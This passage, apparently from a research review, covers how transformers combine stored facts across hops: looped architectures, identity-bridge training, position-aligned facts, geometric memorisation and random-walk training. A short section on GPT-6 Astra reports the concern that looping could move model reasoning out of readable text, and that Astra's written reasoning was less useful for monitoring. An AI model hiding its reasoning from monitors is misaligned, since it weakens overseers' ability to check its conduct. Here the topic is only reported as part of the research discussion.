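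### When the bridge returns in the wrong form

Looping was not enough in the harder, two-graph test of Fu and colleagues, where the unexposed facts have their own entities. The training data also contain fewer two-hop questions, with only two per exposed fact compared with about seven in the experiment by Kohli and colleagues. A plain looped network with two loops answered 71% of new questions about exposed facts but 8% of those about unexposed facts.

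The network had both the bridge and the second fact it needed for the second hop. After the first loop, it gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1, for both exposed and unexposed facts. It could also recall each fact on its own within one loop, so the layers reused in the second loop held the second fact.

The trouble was that the layers had learned facts about each entity from its embedding, but the second loop received the bridge entity in a different form, as the state that the first loop had produced. That state could predict the right entity but pointed in a rather different direction from the entity's embedding. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.33 for exposed facts and 0.27 for unexposed facts. Balesni and colleagues had suspected such a mismatch between the bridge as an output and as an input, and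 Shi found one in edited models.

Fu and colleagues tested this by changing a single state between the loops of the trained network:

h ← (1 − α) · h + α · e

Here h is the state where the bridge should be, and e is the embedding of the entity it predicts most strongly, scaled to a standard size. Setting α to 0.1 raised accuracy on unexposed facts from 8% to 26%, and at about 0.5 accuracy approached 100% on both kinds of fact. The weights had not changed, so the network must already have contained everything it needed to answer.

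Their new architecture, DiscoLoop, makes this correction part of the network. After each loop except the last, it takes the predicted probabilities at every token, uses them to average the embeddings of all possible tokens, and adds the result to the state:

h ← h + α · norm(Σᵥ p(v | h) · eᵥ)

If the network assigns nearly all the probability to Andreas as the bridge, the sum is close to the embedding of Andreas. The next loop receives this sum along with the original state.

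DiscoLoop scored close to 100% on both exposed and unexposed facts in the symbolic task. When the facts and questions were written as simple English sentences, it scored about 95% on unexposed facts, while an ordinary network stayed near zero. On three-hop questions built on unexposed facts, DiscoLoop answered about 65% correctly, and the plain looped network answered almost none correctly.

The researchers also trained language models of 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, a small gain over the plain looped model's 49.3. None of the benchmarks specifically tests whether a model can combine two stored facts.

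### Facts that arrive after the circuit has formed

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that has learned to combine facts can do the same with facts it learns later. They used a network that shares weights between its stages and trained it on a graph like that of Wang and colleagues until it could combine unexposed facts, which took about a million steps. They then fine-tuned it on 2,000 new triples about entities it had already been trained on. The fine-tuning data also contained 8,000 old triples and two-hop questions about them, but no two-hop questions about the new ones.

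The network could combine a new fact with an old one almost immediately if the new fact was the first hop. If it was the second hop, the network found the right bridge but couldn't complete the hop without either another long period of training or many more examples with the new facts. Ye and colleagues found the same asymmetry in ordinary networks. Shared weights therefore don't guarantee that the network can use its internal representation of an entity to retrieve a newly stored fact.

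He, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the route through the bridge forms early, for exposed facts, and that unexposed facts take longer because further training has to connect them to that route, not because the network is still learning a general rule. To support this, they added two-hop examples that used each unexposed fact in both positions, always paired with an exposed one. The network then learned to combine two unexposed facts, through a readable bridge, within 300,000 steps.

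When the added examples used the unexposed facts only as second hops, accuracy also rose late in training, but the bridge was not readable in the middle layers. These networks could not combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence of chaining unless researchers also look inside the network.

This conclusion may be consistent with Kohli and colleagues' results on long chains. Their network quickly extended its procedure to new lengths, but the chains used only exposed facts. A network may have a general way to repeat a lookup and still need training to make each fact available to it.

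### Three conditions for using unexposed facts

Zhang and Chen asked whether a looped network can also learn to combine unexposed facts when the loss covers every token, not only the answer. They wrote the two-graph task of Fu and colleagues as short sentences, such as "Anna's mother is Beth" and "Anna's mother's birthplace is Oslo". An ordinary network, a plain looped network and DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of the questions about unexposed facts correctly, with either kind of training.

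They then built a family of looped networks called Baton. After the first loop, Baton converts the bridge into its embedding, as DiscoLoop does, but writes it into a separate slot that later tokens can read. From their designs and failures, Zhang and Chen derived three conditions that support success:

- Both hops use the same computation that answers questions about single facts.
- The bridge enters the second hop as its token embedding.
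- The token that has to produce the answer cannot read a decoded copy of its own answer from the first loop.

The last condition stops the second loop from copying an answer that the first has memorised. If it could copy the answer, training would no longer exercise the lookup needed for unexposed facts.

The Baton networks differ in how they fill the slots. Baton-H uses the ordinary state at each token. Baton-Q and Baton-Q₀ use an extra state that doesn't have to predict the next word. But when Baton-Q processes a single-fact sentence, it writes the answer into a slot that the answering token can read, which breaks the last condition. The table shows average accuracy on unexposed facts at its peak and at the end of training.

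| Network | Answer-only training, peak | Answer-only training, end | Training on every token, peak | Training on every token, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H and Baton-Q₀ were almost perfect when only the answer counted towards the training loss. Training on every token made Baton-H fail completely, because the state after "Anna's mother's" then had to predict a relation such as "birthplace" and could no longer supply Beth as the bridge.

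Zhang and Chen checked each condition by changing one thing at a time. When they removed the conflicting prediction from Baton-H's loss, its peak accuracy rose from 0% to 93%, although it later fell. When they hid the copied answer in Baton-Q during answer-only training, its final accuracy rose from 29% to 80%. The clearest result came from Baton-Q₀, which had an unconverted internal state in the slot instead of the embedding. It found the right bridge for at least 99.9% of unexposed questions but answered only 2% of them, compared with 92% on exposed facts. A network can evidently learn to use an unusual form of an entity that has often been a bridge in training, without learning to use that form for other entities.

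The conditions come from small networks and one sentence pattern, and they don't hold everywhere. Kohli and colleagues' looped networks passed on the bridge only as an internal state, yet they learned to combine unexposed facts. They were trained on about 6.8 two-hop questions per fact overall, and their unexposed facts came from the same graph as the exposed ones. When Zhang and Chen doubled their two-hop sentences from two to four per exposed fact, the plain looped network still failed on unexposed facts. More examples may compensate for the wrong form of the bridge, but the number needed is unknown.

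### Why DiscoLoop works in one paper and fails in the other

DiscoLoop adds a decoded prediction at every token, including the one that produces the answer. In Zhang and Chen's runs, its first loop memorised the two-hop training answers and its second loop copied them. They confirmed this by replacing the embedding added at the answering token with that of a wrong entity. The final answer changed to that entity in 99% of training questions and in all test questions. Replacing the bridge in the same way redirected at most 1% of the answers.

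In the second paper, DiscoLoop failed on unexposed facts in all 32 runs, across various formats and settings. With the added prediction removed only at the answering token, it scored 97% and 100% in two runs of the symbolic task. The main idea of Fu and colleagues, that the bridge should return as an embedding, therefore holds up there too.

In their own experiments, Fu and colleagues also saw the first loop memorise the training answers early on. Around epoch 500 it could no longer give those answers, and accuracy on new questions jumped at the same time. In the runs by Zhang and Chen, the first loop could still answer over 90% of the training questions at the end. Fu and colleagues don't give the size of their network or the training settings for this task, so Zhang and Chen had to choose their own. They don't know which difference in setup let the original network stop copying.

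### The decline under ordinary training

Even Baton-Q₀, which meets all three conditions, did not keep its ability when trained on every token. Four of its six runs reached 89–98% on unexposed facts and then declined. The other two peaked at about 50%.

The loss in accuracy came from the second hop, and it affected only entities that had never been bridges in training. At the end of training the network still recalled every fact about these entities, and in nearly all runs it found the bridge for at least 86% of the questions. Writing the correct bridge into the slot by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

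Zhang and Chen first suspected that the decline came from the randomness of the text, since each sentence shows only one of the relations that could follow "Anna's mother's". They replaced that single word with the actual frequencies of all the words that followed the phrase in the training data. This raised the peak from 78% to 93% and the final accuracy from 49% to 73%, but accuracy still declined. It also declined when they used idealised probabilities that treated all entities alike, so that the network had no arbitrary frequencies to memorise.

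With these idealised probabilities, they could trace the decline to a single prediction, the relation after "Anna's mother's". Leaving that prediction out of the loss kept accuracy at 99–100%. With ordinary training targets, leaving it out only delayed the decline, and final accuracy averaged 61%. Changing the learning rate and weight decay did not reliably help, and doubling the number of two-hop sentences lowered average final accuracy. Zhang and Chen do not know how predicting the relation damages the second hop.

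Ordinary text constantly requires this kind of prediction, because a description such as "Anna's mother" is usually followed by more about that person. The decline might therefore affect large models too. But these networks had about 3.4 million parameters and went through the same 20,000 sentences 3,000 times, which is very unlike how large models are trained.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

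OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-6 Astra to show whether looping explains its four- to five-hop answers. The claim that Astra is a looped transformer comes from a report by the news site The Information, published shortly before the model's release in September 2026. According to Raschka, the report used inside information to state that Astra uses looping. A broker's note quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) dates the report to 1 September, but describes it as stating only that OpenAI may be using the technique.

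OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote about the model on 9 September. He thought it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but attributed most of its improvement to better training methods and data.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the coverage without saying whether Astra has loops. He wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This could describe a stack as deep as GPT-4's that runs twice, an ordinary network with up to twice as many layers, or an ordinary network no deeper than GPT-4. It rules out running a stack as deep as GPT-4's many times for each token.

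Pachocki was answering the concern that looping would let models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. He said that monitoring written reasoning is fragile and getting harder, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. OpenAI's safety report on Astra found Astra's written reasoning somewhat less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and less informative. Raschka points out that this doesn't show that looping is the cause, since more capable models often need fewer written steps.

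## Whether single facts can be made to combine without training on paths

Looped networks change the architecture so that the network can use one copy of a fact at either hop. A simpler remedy, which two teams have tried in small networks, would keep the ordinary transformer and change only how the training data present single facts. If that were enough, nobody would have to write out paths through a knowledge graph, and the number of paths multiplies with every hop. Other researchers have found that networks trained only on single links sometimes learn the overall shape of a graph, so the weights may already contain some knowledge of how facts connect.

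### Examples that map an entity to itself

In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trace the failure to the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues had suspected between the bridge as the output of one fact and as the input of the next. They tested this with activation patching in a GPT-2-style network, taking its internal state after a subject and a first relation and putting it where the bridge's name belongs in the second fact. The network could not produce the right answer from that state.

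A remedy called the identity bridge adds one very short training example for each bridge entity, with the entity's name (for example, "Casper Andreas") as both input and target. The other training examples are all single triples, so every two-hop test question uses unexposed facts.

The artificial world in these experiments is very simple, with one to nine first-hop relations per subject and only one second-hop relation. With one first-hop relation, 12-layer networks built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly. When Lin and colleagues kept correct identity examples for only some of the bridges, accuracy closely matched the share they had kept.

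### A table of scores worked by hand

To explain the effect, Lin and colleagues analyse a model so small that it amounts to a table. Each input token has a row of scores, one for every possible output. The model adds the rows for the tokens in the question and outputs whatever has the highest total.

Suppose every film has one director, no two films share a director, and every director has a different birthplace. The scores below come from an example in the paper's proof, leaving out small corrections that shrink as the number of entities grows. These scores fit training data that include the identity examples.

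| Input token | Casper Andreas | Any other director | Sweden | Any other birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violet Tendencies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Casper Andreas | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| director | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| place of birth | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the rows gives these totals:

| Question | Casper Andreas | Any other director | Sweden | Any other birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
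| Casper Andreas (identity example) | **2** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Violet Tendencies, director | **1.5** | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Casper Andreas, place of birth | 1 | −1 | **2** | 1 |
| Violet Tendencies, director, place of birth | 0.5 | −0.5 | **1** | 0.5 |

The first three questions are training examples, and the right output leads by at least 1 in each. The last is the two-hop question, which is not in the training data, and the model outputs "Sweden".

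Without the identity examples, a simpler table fits the data. The film's row gives 1 to Casper Andreas, his row gives 1 to Sweden, and every other score is 0. For the two-hop question, Andreas scores 1 and Sweden scores 0, so the model answers with the director instead of Sweden.

The identity examples force the model to use the relations. "Casper Andreas" alone must now produce Andreas, but "Casper Andreas" with "place of birth" must produce Sweden, so that relation has to lower the scores of people and raise those of places. The film's own row also now gives 0.5 to Sweden, although no training example requires this.

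### Why the film acquires a score for Sweden

With the extra 0.5, the film's scores for Andreas and Sweden are 1 and 0.5, half of the 2 and 1 in Andreas's own row. The two rows therefore follow a single pattern, which makes the table simpler. A table that needs few separate patterns has low rank, and usually a smaller nuclear norm, which is the sum of the patterns' strengths. Earlier theory shows that long training pushes this model towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give every training answer a lead of at least 1.

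We can calculate the saving from the four scores that link the film and Andreas to Andreas and Sweden. If x is the film's score for Sweden, their nuclear norm is:

√(1² + x² + 2² + 1² + 2·|1·1 − 2·x|)

This is √8 ≈ 2.83 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum, √6.25 = 2.5, when x is 0.5. The same reduction applies to every film, so in a large world it outweighs the small increases elsewhere in the table.

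Without the identity examples, Andreas's row doesn't need a score for Andreas. The four scores are then 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a nuclear norm of 2, and giving the film a score for Sweden does not lower the norm. Lin and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that the table with the lowest nuclear norm answers every two-hop question correctly if training includes the identity examples, and fails on every one if it doesn't. The proof covers only this small model, in a large world with one first-hop relation.

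### An association instead of a chain

This model associates the film directly with Sweden, without looking up the director and then his birthplace. Lin and colleagues call this a shortcut. They find a similar pattern of scores in their standard GPT-2 network and conclude that it probably works the same way. This shortcut differs from the ones that inflate released models' test scores, because the film and Sweden never appeared together in training. The model must have derived the link during training from two separate facts.

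Such associations can be wrong. If the question is just "Violet Tendencies, place of birth", the totals are 1.5 for Sweden, 1 for any other birthplace and 0 for Andreas, so the model answers Sweden even though Violet Tendencies is a film and has no place of birth.

Lin and colleagues looked for the same thing in pretrained language models, which they fine-tuned on real single facts. They used prompts such as "the novel was born in the city of", which leave out the middle relation. When a model had learned to answer a two-hop question, the probability of the right city after such a prompt had also risen. It rose only slightly for questions the model still got wrong. This fits their explanation, but a model that chains facts properly might also guess that "the novel" means its author.

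Associations become less useful as the number of relations grows. If a film has a director and a screenwriter born in different countries, its row adds to the scores of both countries. The row for "director" adds the same scores for every film, so it helps little in choosing between them. In the experiments, accuracy fell steadily for all the networks as the number of first-hop relations rose from one to nine.

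Smaller initial random weights or stronger weight decay slowed this fall. In those networks, the state after a subject and relation also moved closer to the state for the bridge's own name, so the networks may have relied more on the bridge. Identity examples were not enough for three-hop questions, even with one relation per hop. The small model learned to answer three-hop questions only when its training data included two-hop examples.

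Lin and colleagues also suggest that pretraining already gives large models something like the identity bridge, because ordinary text teaches them to repeat words. Checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 could reliably repeat the names of bridge entities. But Llama 3 8B, which can presumably repeat words too, scored at chance on Balesni and colleagues' test with invented couples, so a general ability to copy names doesn't seem to be enough to combine facts.

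### Showing each fact where the second hop needs it

Venuto and Venuto change the position at which the network receives a fact. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, the bridge entity emerges at the second position of a two-hop question, and the network looks up the second fact at the third position. The single fact "Casper Andreas, place of birth" puts both tokens one position too early for that lookup.

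They therefore show every triple a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single fact | Casper Andreas | place of birth | – | Sweden |
| Position-aligned fact | (placeholder) | Casper Andreas | place of birth | Sweden |
| Two-hop question | Violet Tendencies | director | place of birth | Sweden |

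The new example contains no information beyond the original triple. It puts the second relation where it appears in the two-hop question, and names the bridge where the network would otherwise have to work it out.

Their main graph has 200 entities and 20 relations, with 20 arrows leaving each entity. This makes 4,000 triples, of which 5% are unexposed. The network has eight layers, like that of Wang and colleagues. Its training data include about 48,000 two-hop questions built on exposed facts. With the extra examples, its accuracy on questions about unexposed facts rose to 100% after the usual long delay, but without them it stayed near zero.

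Venuto and Venuto then removed one part of the training data at a time:

| Triples shown in the new position | Two-hop examples of exposed facts | Result on unexposed facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | Full success |
| Unexposed only | Yes | Failure |
| All exposed, some unexposed | Yes | Partial success |
| All | No | Failure |

The second row shows that putting an unexposed fact in the right position makes it usable only if the exposed facts appear there too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that exposed facts connect the two formats, because the network is trained on them both in the new position and in two-hop questions. This may lead it to process all facts in the new position in the same way, including those it has never seen in a chain. They didn't examine the network's internal states after this training, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

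In the last row, the network also failed on new questions about exposed facts. The method therefore still requires training on some two-hop examples, but those examples don't have to include every fact. At least for this kind of artificial data, that conflicts with the claim by Karmim and colleagues that a network can combine facts only about entities exposed in multi-hop examples.

It is unclear how much the method saves in practice, because 95% of the facts in this experiment were exposed. The method would be much more useful if exposing a small share were enough, but Venuto and Venuto did not test that. There is some reason to doubt it, because Ye and colleagues' success with unexposed first hops disappeared when they exposed fewer triples.

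The method also worked less well on a graph with ten times as many entities, the size Wang and colleagues used. Accuracy on unexposed facts began to rise much later and had not reached 100% when training stopped. Showing only some of the unexposed facts in the new position produced no success. More training might have helped in both cases.

Venuto and Venuto also tried the identity bridge on their smaller graph, without any two-hop examples. Accuracy was zero on both exposed and unexposed facts. This agrees with the decline Lin and colleagues saw as the number of relations grew, since here each of 20 relations can appear at either hop. The experiment isn't an exact repeat of theirs, and it doesn't test whether identity examples would help a network that also trains on two-hop questions.

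Ordinary sentences don't have fixed positions for each hop, so it is hard to say what would count as a position-aligned fact in real text. Varying the wording and order is probably not enough, because Karmim and colleagues varied both and their networks still failed on unexposed people.

### Learning the shape of a graph from its links

Neither team gave its networks any information about a graph beyond its triples and, in one case, some two-hop questions. But networks can sometimes infer how distant entities are connected from single links alone. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, distinguish two ways to store a link between entities u and v:

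lookup: score(u, v) = eᵤᵀ W eᵥ

geometry: score(u, v) = eᵤ · eᵥ

Here eᵤ and eᵥ are the entities' embeddings. In a lookup, the embeddings can be random, because the matrix W records which pairs are linked. In geometric storage, the embeddings record the links, and those of connected entities point in similar directions. Entities several links apart can also get similar embeddings, even if they never appear in the same example.

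To test for geometry, the researchers used a path-star graph, which has a central hub and thousands of separate arms. They trained a 12-layer transformer on all the links in both directions. They also trained it to name the first entity after the hub when given the last entity on the same arm, using 75% of the arms for training and the rest for testing.

The network reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen arms, in graphs of up to 50,000 entities, where a random guess among the arms would be right at most once in 5,000 tries. Mamba, a different type of network, also succeeded. The task should be very difficult with a lookup, because the network would have to follow the arm back one link at a time without writing anything down, and training checks only whether the final answer is right.

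This is possible because the embeddings of the first and last entities on an arm point in similar directions. The network can therefore choose the hub's neighbour whose embedding is closest to that of the last entity, without working back along the arm. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the embeddings at their initial values, the transformer failed even after 50,000 passes through the data.

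The similarity also appeared in networks trained only on links, with no questions about whole arms. When the researchers fine-tuned such a transformer on those questions, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms, so it had evidently learned something from the links alone about which entities belong together. The accuracy soon collapsed with further training.

Two details limit the comparison with ordinary facts. On these large graphs, the transformer needed to see links in both directions, not just forward ones. It also learned faster with filler tokens before the answer, which had helped released models in Greenblatt's tests too.

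When the researchers put a new graph in each prompt instead, the network did no better than chance, even with two arms. Detkov and colleagues found the opposite in released models, which combined facts far better from the prompt than from memory. A network can arrange its embeddings over thousands of training steps when it memorises one fixed graph, but not when it sees a graph only once.

### How single links reveal the larger shape

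Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry to the graph's spectrum, which is computed from a table of its links. The table, A, has a 1 for every linked pair of entities and a 0 elsewhere. Its kth power, Aᵏ, counts the routes of k steps between each pair. An eigenvector of A is a list of numbers, one for each entity, that A only rescales, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue. Aᵏ rescales the same list by λᵏ, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues increasingly dominate Aᵏ as routes get longer.

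One of the graphs in the study is a ring of 15 entities. Its eigenvectors are waves around the ring, and a wave that repeats m times has the eigenvalue 2 · cos(2πm ÷ 15), which is about 1.83 for one repetition and 1.34 for two. Over five steps, these become about 20.4 and 4.3, so the slower wave goes from 1.4 times as strong as the faster one to nearly five times as strong. The slowest wave comes in two versions, a sine and a cosine, which together give each entity a position on a circle. A network that keeps mainly these two waves will arrange the entities in a ring, even though each training example mentions only two neighbours.

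A simple two-layer model did this. It can store links only as similarity between embeddings, and it used two dimensions for the ring although it had 100 available. Transformers learned similar but less tidy shapes, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that transformers mix geometry with a lookup.

It isn't known why deeper networks form a geometry. In a small test network with frozen embeddings, a lookup formed within two training steps, while the geometry took 100 or more. The geometry also doesn't need less storage than a lookup for sparse graphs such as a ring.

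The spectrum may also explain the identity bridge. Geometric storage tends to give an entity a high score for itself, because its embedding is perfectly aligned with itself. If the graph has no links from entities to themselves, that score is a mistake. A network can correct it with a zigzag pattern that pushes neighbours apart. On the ring, the strongest zigzag has an eigenvalue of −1.96, larger in magnitude than the slowest wave's 1.83.

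Linking every entity to itself adds 1 to each eigenvalue. The zigzag's eigenvalue falls to 0.96 in magnitude, while the slowest wave's rises to 2.83. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added these links, the embeddings formed a much smoother ring. The identity examples also link each entity to itself, so they may help by bringing entities such as the film and Sweden closer together. Consistent with this, the film's row in the table of scores comes to resemble the director's.

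### Graphs that networks memorise without learning their shape

*When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty, 2026) reports that the geometry, in which distances inside the network match distances in the graph, often failed to appear. The researchers trained transformers to name a valid next entity for each of 60 entities, and the networks were at least 99.9% accurate on every type of graph. The researchers then used a rank correlation to compare distances between the networks' internal states with the number of steps between entities in the graph. A correlation of 1 would mean that entities closer in the graph were always closer inside the network.

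| Graph | Rank correlation | Variation in distance explained by steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.04 | 0% |
| Chain | 0.04 | 0% |
| Three random links per entity | 0.33 | 5% |
| Small world | 0.63 | 43% |

A small-world graph has mostly local links and a few random long ones. The researchers also tried a star graph, but every distance they could measure in it was one step, so they couldn't calculate a correlation.

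Reddy and colleagues conclude that a geometry appears only when the graph and the training task make entities hard to interchange. On a ring, every entity has the same place in the overall pattern, so many arrangements fit the data equally well. That explanation is less obvious for a chain, where each entity is a different distance from the end, but the researchers argue that entities can still be interchangeable for the training task because each has a single successor.

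Shared neighbours may be a simpler explanation. In a small world, nearby entities often link to the same others, so the network has to make similar predictions for them, which encourages similar internal states. In a one-way ring or chain, no two entities have the same successor.

The ring result conflicts with the earlier study, but the two studies measure different things. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked mainly at the directions of the input embeddings, and they count zigzag patterns as geometry too. The table above uses straight-line distances in the last layer, where a zigzag would score badly. The direction of the links also matters. In a one-way ring of 60 entities, the next entity is one step away, but the route back takes 59 steps. If the correlation includes both routes, even a perfect circle would score zero. Link direction can't explain the chain result, because a straight line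 would score 1 there, and Reddy and colleagues report that two-way links did not change their main conclusion.

How a network stores a graph depends on the training settings as well as the graph's shape. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a network stored a ring as a pure lookup when they started from larger random embeddings and used a low learning rate. A higher learning rate, stronger weight decay or smaller starting values brought the geometry back.

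### Why closeness is not an answer

These results rule out the strongest version of the claim that networks memorise triples without learning how they connect, because some networks learn about connections several links long from training on single links alone. But the links in both studies have no relation names, so each training example shows only that two entities are connected. A network can also succeed on the path-star task by finding which of the hub's neighbours is closest.

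A question about a knowledge graph is about one particular connection. Through its director, Casper Andreas, *Violet Tendencies* is two links from Sweden, the year 1972 and *A Four Letter Word*, so closeness alone can't show which of them is his place of birth. The network could use the last relation, place of birth, to rule out the year and the other film, but it would still have to distinguish Sweden from the birthplace of the screenwriter, Jesse Archer, which is also two links away. The same problem limits the identity bridge when a subject has several relations.

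Closeness is even less helpful in the random graphs that most controlled experiments use. In the smaller graph of Venuto and Venuto, 400 two-hop chains start from each entity, but there are only 200 entities. Each entity can therefore reach about 86% of the others in two hops, so knowing which entities are two hops away barely narrows down the answer. A network that fails on such a graph may still have learned something about the graph's shape.

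Real knowledge graphs have more structure to learn, since films, people and places form clusters. A geometry might help a model narrow down the possible answers, but it might also lead to false ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that geometric storage could produce associations that don't exist. A geometry also doesn't provide answers without further training. Even in the path-star task, where closeness is enough, the networks were trained on complete questions for three quarters of the arms before they could answer questions about the rest.

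## Training text made from graph paths and neighbourhoods

Writing the connections between facts into the training text is a more direct remedy than relying on single links. Some researchers copy paths from a knowledge graph, while others have a large language model write prose about connected entities. An early experiment with copied paths, by Misra and colleagues, produced a large improvement, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from the graph.

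### 95,000 memorised triples

Misra and colleagues used two models from T5, an older Google language model family, with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Their graph consisted of the facts behind the two-hop questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a test set based on Wikidata. It had about 95,000 triples, 98,000 entities and 29 relations.

They first trained both models on single triples. Half of the training text was ordinary web text, so that the models would keep their general language ability. The larger model could complete 96% of the triples after about 27 passes through the graph, and the smaller one after about 54.

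They then fine-tuned the larger model on two-hop questions with only the final answer as the target. It answered 13.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 12.9% for the same model without the memorised triples, so learning the facts had hardly helped.

Much of the model's trouble with two-hop questions arises before it has to combine facts, when it has to get from an English question to a fact it memorised as "Inception ; director". The researchers also turned the triples into simple questions, such as "Who is the director of *Inception*?" After fine-tuning on questions like these, the larger model answered only 43.6% of new ones correctly. If its errors on the two hops were independent, it could find both facts for only 0.436² ≈ 19% of two-hop questions. The scoring also lowers the figures, because an answer has to match the listed one exactly, so "British" counts as wrong if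 the list has "United Kingdom".

### Random walks and soft prompts

The researchers next sampled random walks of two hops, up to 20 from each entity, and repeated this five times. After removing duplicates and setting aside paths for testing, they had 155,311 for training. Each example gives the model the first entity and the relations, and the target is the complete path:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
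| Violet Tendencies ; director ; place of birth | Violet Tendencies ; director ; Casper Andreas ; place of birth ; Sweden |

At this stage they trained only a soft prompt, a set of 100 extra vectors (lists of numbers) placed before the input, and left the model's weights unchanged. Training adjusts the vectors directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words. The weights still hold the facts learned from single triples, and the soft prompt changes how the model uses those facts.

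With this prompt, the larger model wrote out 58% of the held-out validation paths without error, and the smaller one wrote out 23%.

The first question-answering method, Parse-then-Hop, runs the same model twice with different soft prompts. One test question asks where the director of the 1995 film *New World* is buried. The first prompt makes the model translate the question into "New World ; director ; place of burial". The second prompt, trained on random walks, makes the model complete the path to "New World ; director ; Alain Corneau ; place of burial ; Père Lachaise Cemetery", where the last entity is the answer. The model fine-tuned to answer directly gave "New York".

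The second method, MixHop, needs only one run, which trains a single soft prompt on an equal mixture of random walks and questions. The target is a complete path in both cases. For the question "Who is Harriet Hemings's maternal grandfather?", the model wrote "Harriet Hemings ; mother ; Sally Hemings ; father ; John Wayles". It had to infer that a maternal grandfather is the mother's father. The fine-tuned model answered "Betty Hemings".

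Misra and colleagues also adapted an existing technique, SPoT, which starts from the prompt trained on random walks and trains it further on the questions. These are the scores on 6,768 two-hop test questions:

| Method, after memorising the triples | The model writes | 770 million parameters | 11 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt trained on questions only | The answer | 5.3% | 8.6% |
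| Fine-tuning of all weights | The answer | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| SPoT | The path | 7.2% | 20.0% |
| MixHop | The path | 6.6% | 23.1% |
| Parse-then-Hop | The path | 8.6% | 29.4% |

With the larger model, Parse-then-Hop scored more than twice as high as ordinary fine-tuning. With the smaller model, all three path methods scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because the smaller model could rarely complete a new path even when given the relations.

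Translating the question was easier than completing the path. The larger model got both relations right for 99% of questions and the whole translation right for 80%. Most of its errors were small mistakes in the starting entity's name, such as leaving out "(film)". If errors in the two steps were independent, 80% success at translation and 58% at completing paths would give about 46% overall. The actual score was 29%, so the test questions were probably harder than the validation paths.

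### What the improvement consists of

The models in the first two rows of the table answer immediately, while those in the last three write down the bridge first. Once "Alain Corneau" is in the text, the model only has to recall where he is buried. Written reasoning can make an enormous difference on its own, as it did for GPT-4o on the SOCRATES test. Misra and colleagues did not train a model to write out the path for the training questions without also showing it random walks, and such a model might have gained just as much.

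The path methods also return to the format in which the model memorised its facts. A model answering in one step must find "Alain Corneau" from an English sentence, and the results on simple questions suggest that this alone causes many failures. Parse-then-Hop first converts the sentence into entities and relations separated by semicolons, then looks up the facts. The rise from 13.5% to 29.4% therefore reflects the combined effect of the random walks, the written bridge and the familiar format.

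The soft prompt could not have memorised whole paths behind the test questions, because the random walks used for training did not include them. But the researchers held out only one path for each test question, so the same triples could still appear in other walks. For example, one training walk might go from *New World* through Corneau to his birthplace, and another from a different film through Corneau to Père Lachaise. Most of the tested facts were therefore exposed in training walks, so the test can't show whether training on some paths helps a model combine facts that it has only ever seen alone. Misra and colleagues describe it as a partial version of stricter tests of generalisation.

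### Random walks as pretraining text

Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-type networks from scratch on random walks to see how connected text affects latent answers. Each entity and each relation was a single token, each triple a three-token sentence, and each walk a paragraph. The networks then had to complete triples that were missing from the graph but usually followed from other triples, the same kind of task that He, Wang and Wang gave LLaMA-2. They had to name the entity immediately, without first writing out a bridge entity.

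The researchers used five knowledge graphs and maximum walk lengths from 1 to 20. A walk of length 1 is one random triple, so that condition is single-triple training. Accuracy generally rose a great deal between lengths 1 and 5, then peaked at a length that depended on the graph, and in most cases fell slightly for longer walks. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues suggest that very long walks contain too many unrelated triples.

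They propose that the network adds up the evidence from all the paths between two entities. For a missing triple with subject x and relation r, the score of a possible object y is:

S(y | x, r) = Σₕ wᵣ(h) · P(y | x, h)

Here h is a rule, a sequence of relations such as "neighbour of, located in". P(y | x, h) is the probability that a random walk from x follows that sequence and ends at y, and wᵣ(h) is the rule's weight for this relation. Suppose Sweden's region is missing from the graph. Sweden has two arrows, to its neighbours Norway and Finland, and each of those has four arrows, one of which leads to Northern Europe. Each route has a probability of ½ × ¼ = ⅛, so the probability of reaching Northern Europe under this rule is ¼. If the rule predicts location reliably, it has a high weight, which gives Northern Europe a high score.

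The researchers fitted these weights separately and compared the resulting predictions with the network's. On a small graph of countries, accuracy was similar. On a medical graph with 49 relations, the network did better, possibly because it could judge how useful a rule was for each subject. They regard this account as one of several possible explanations.

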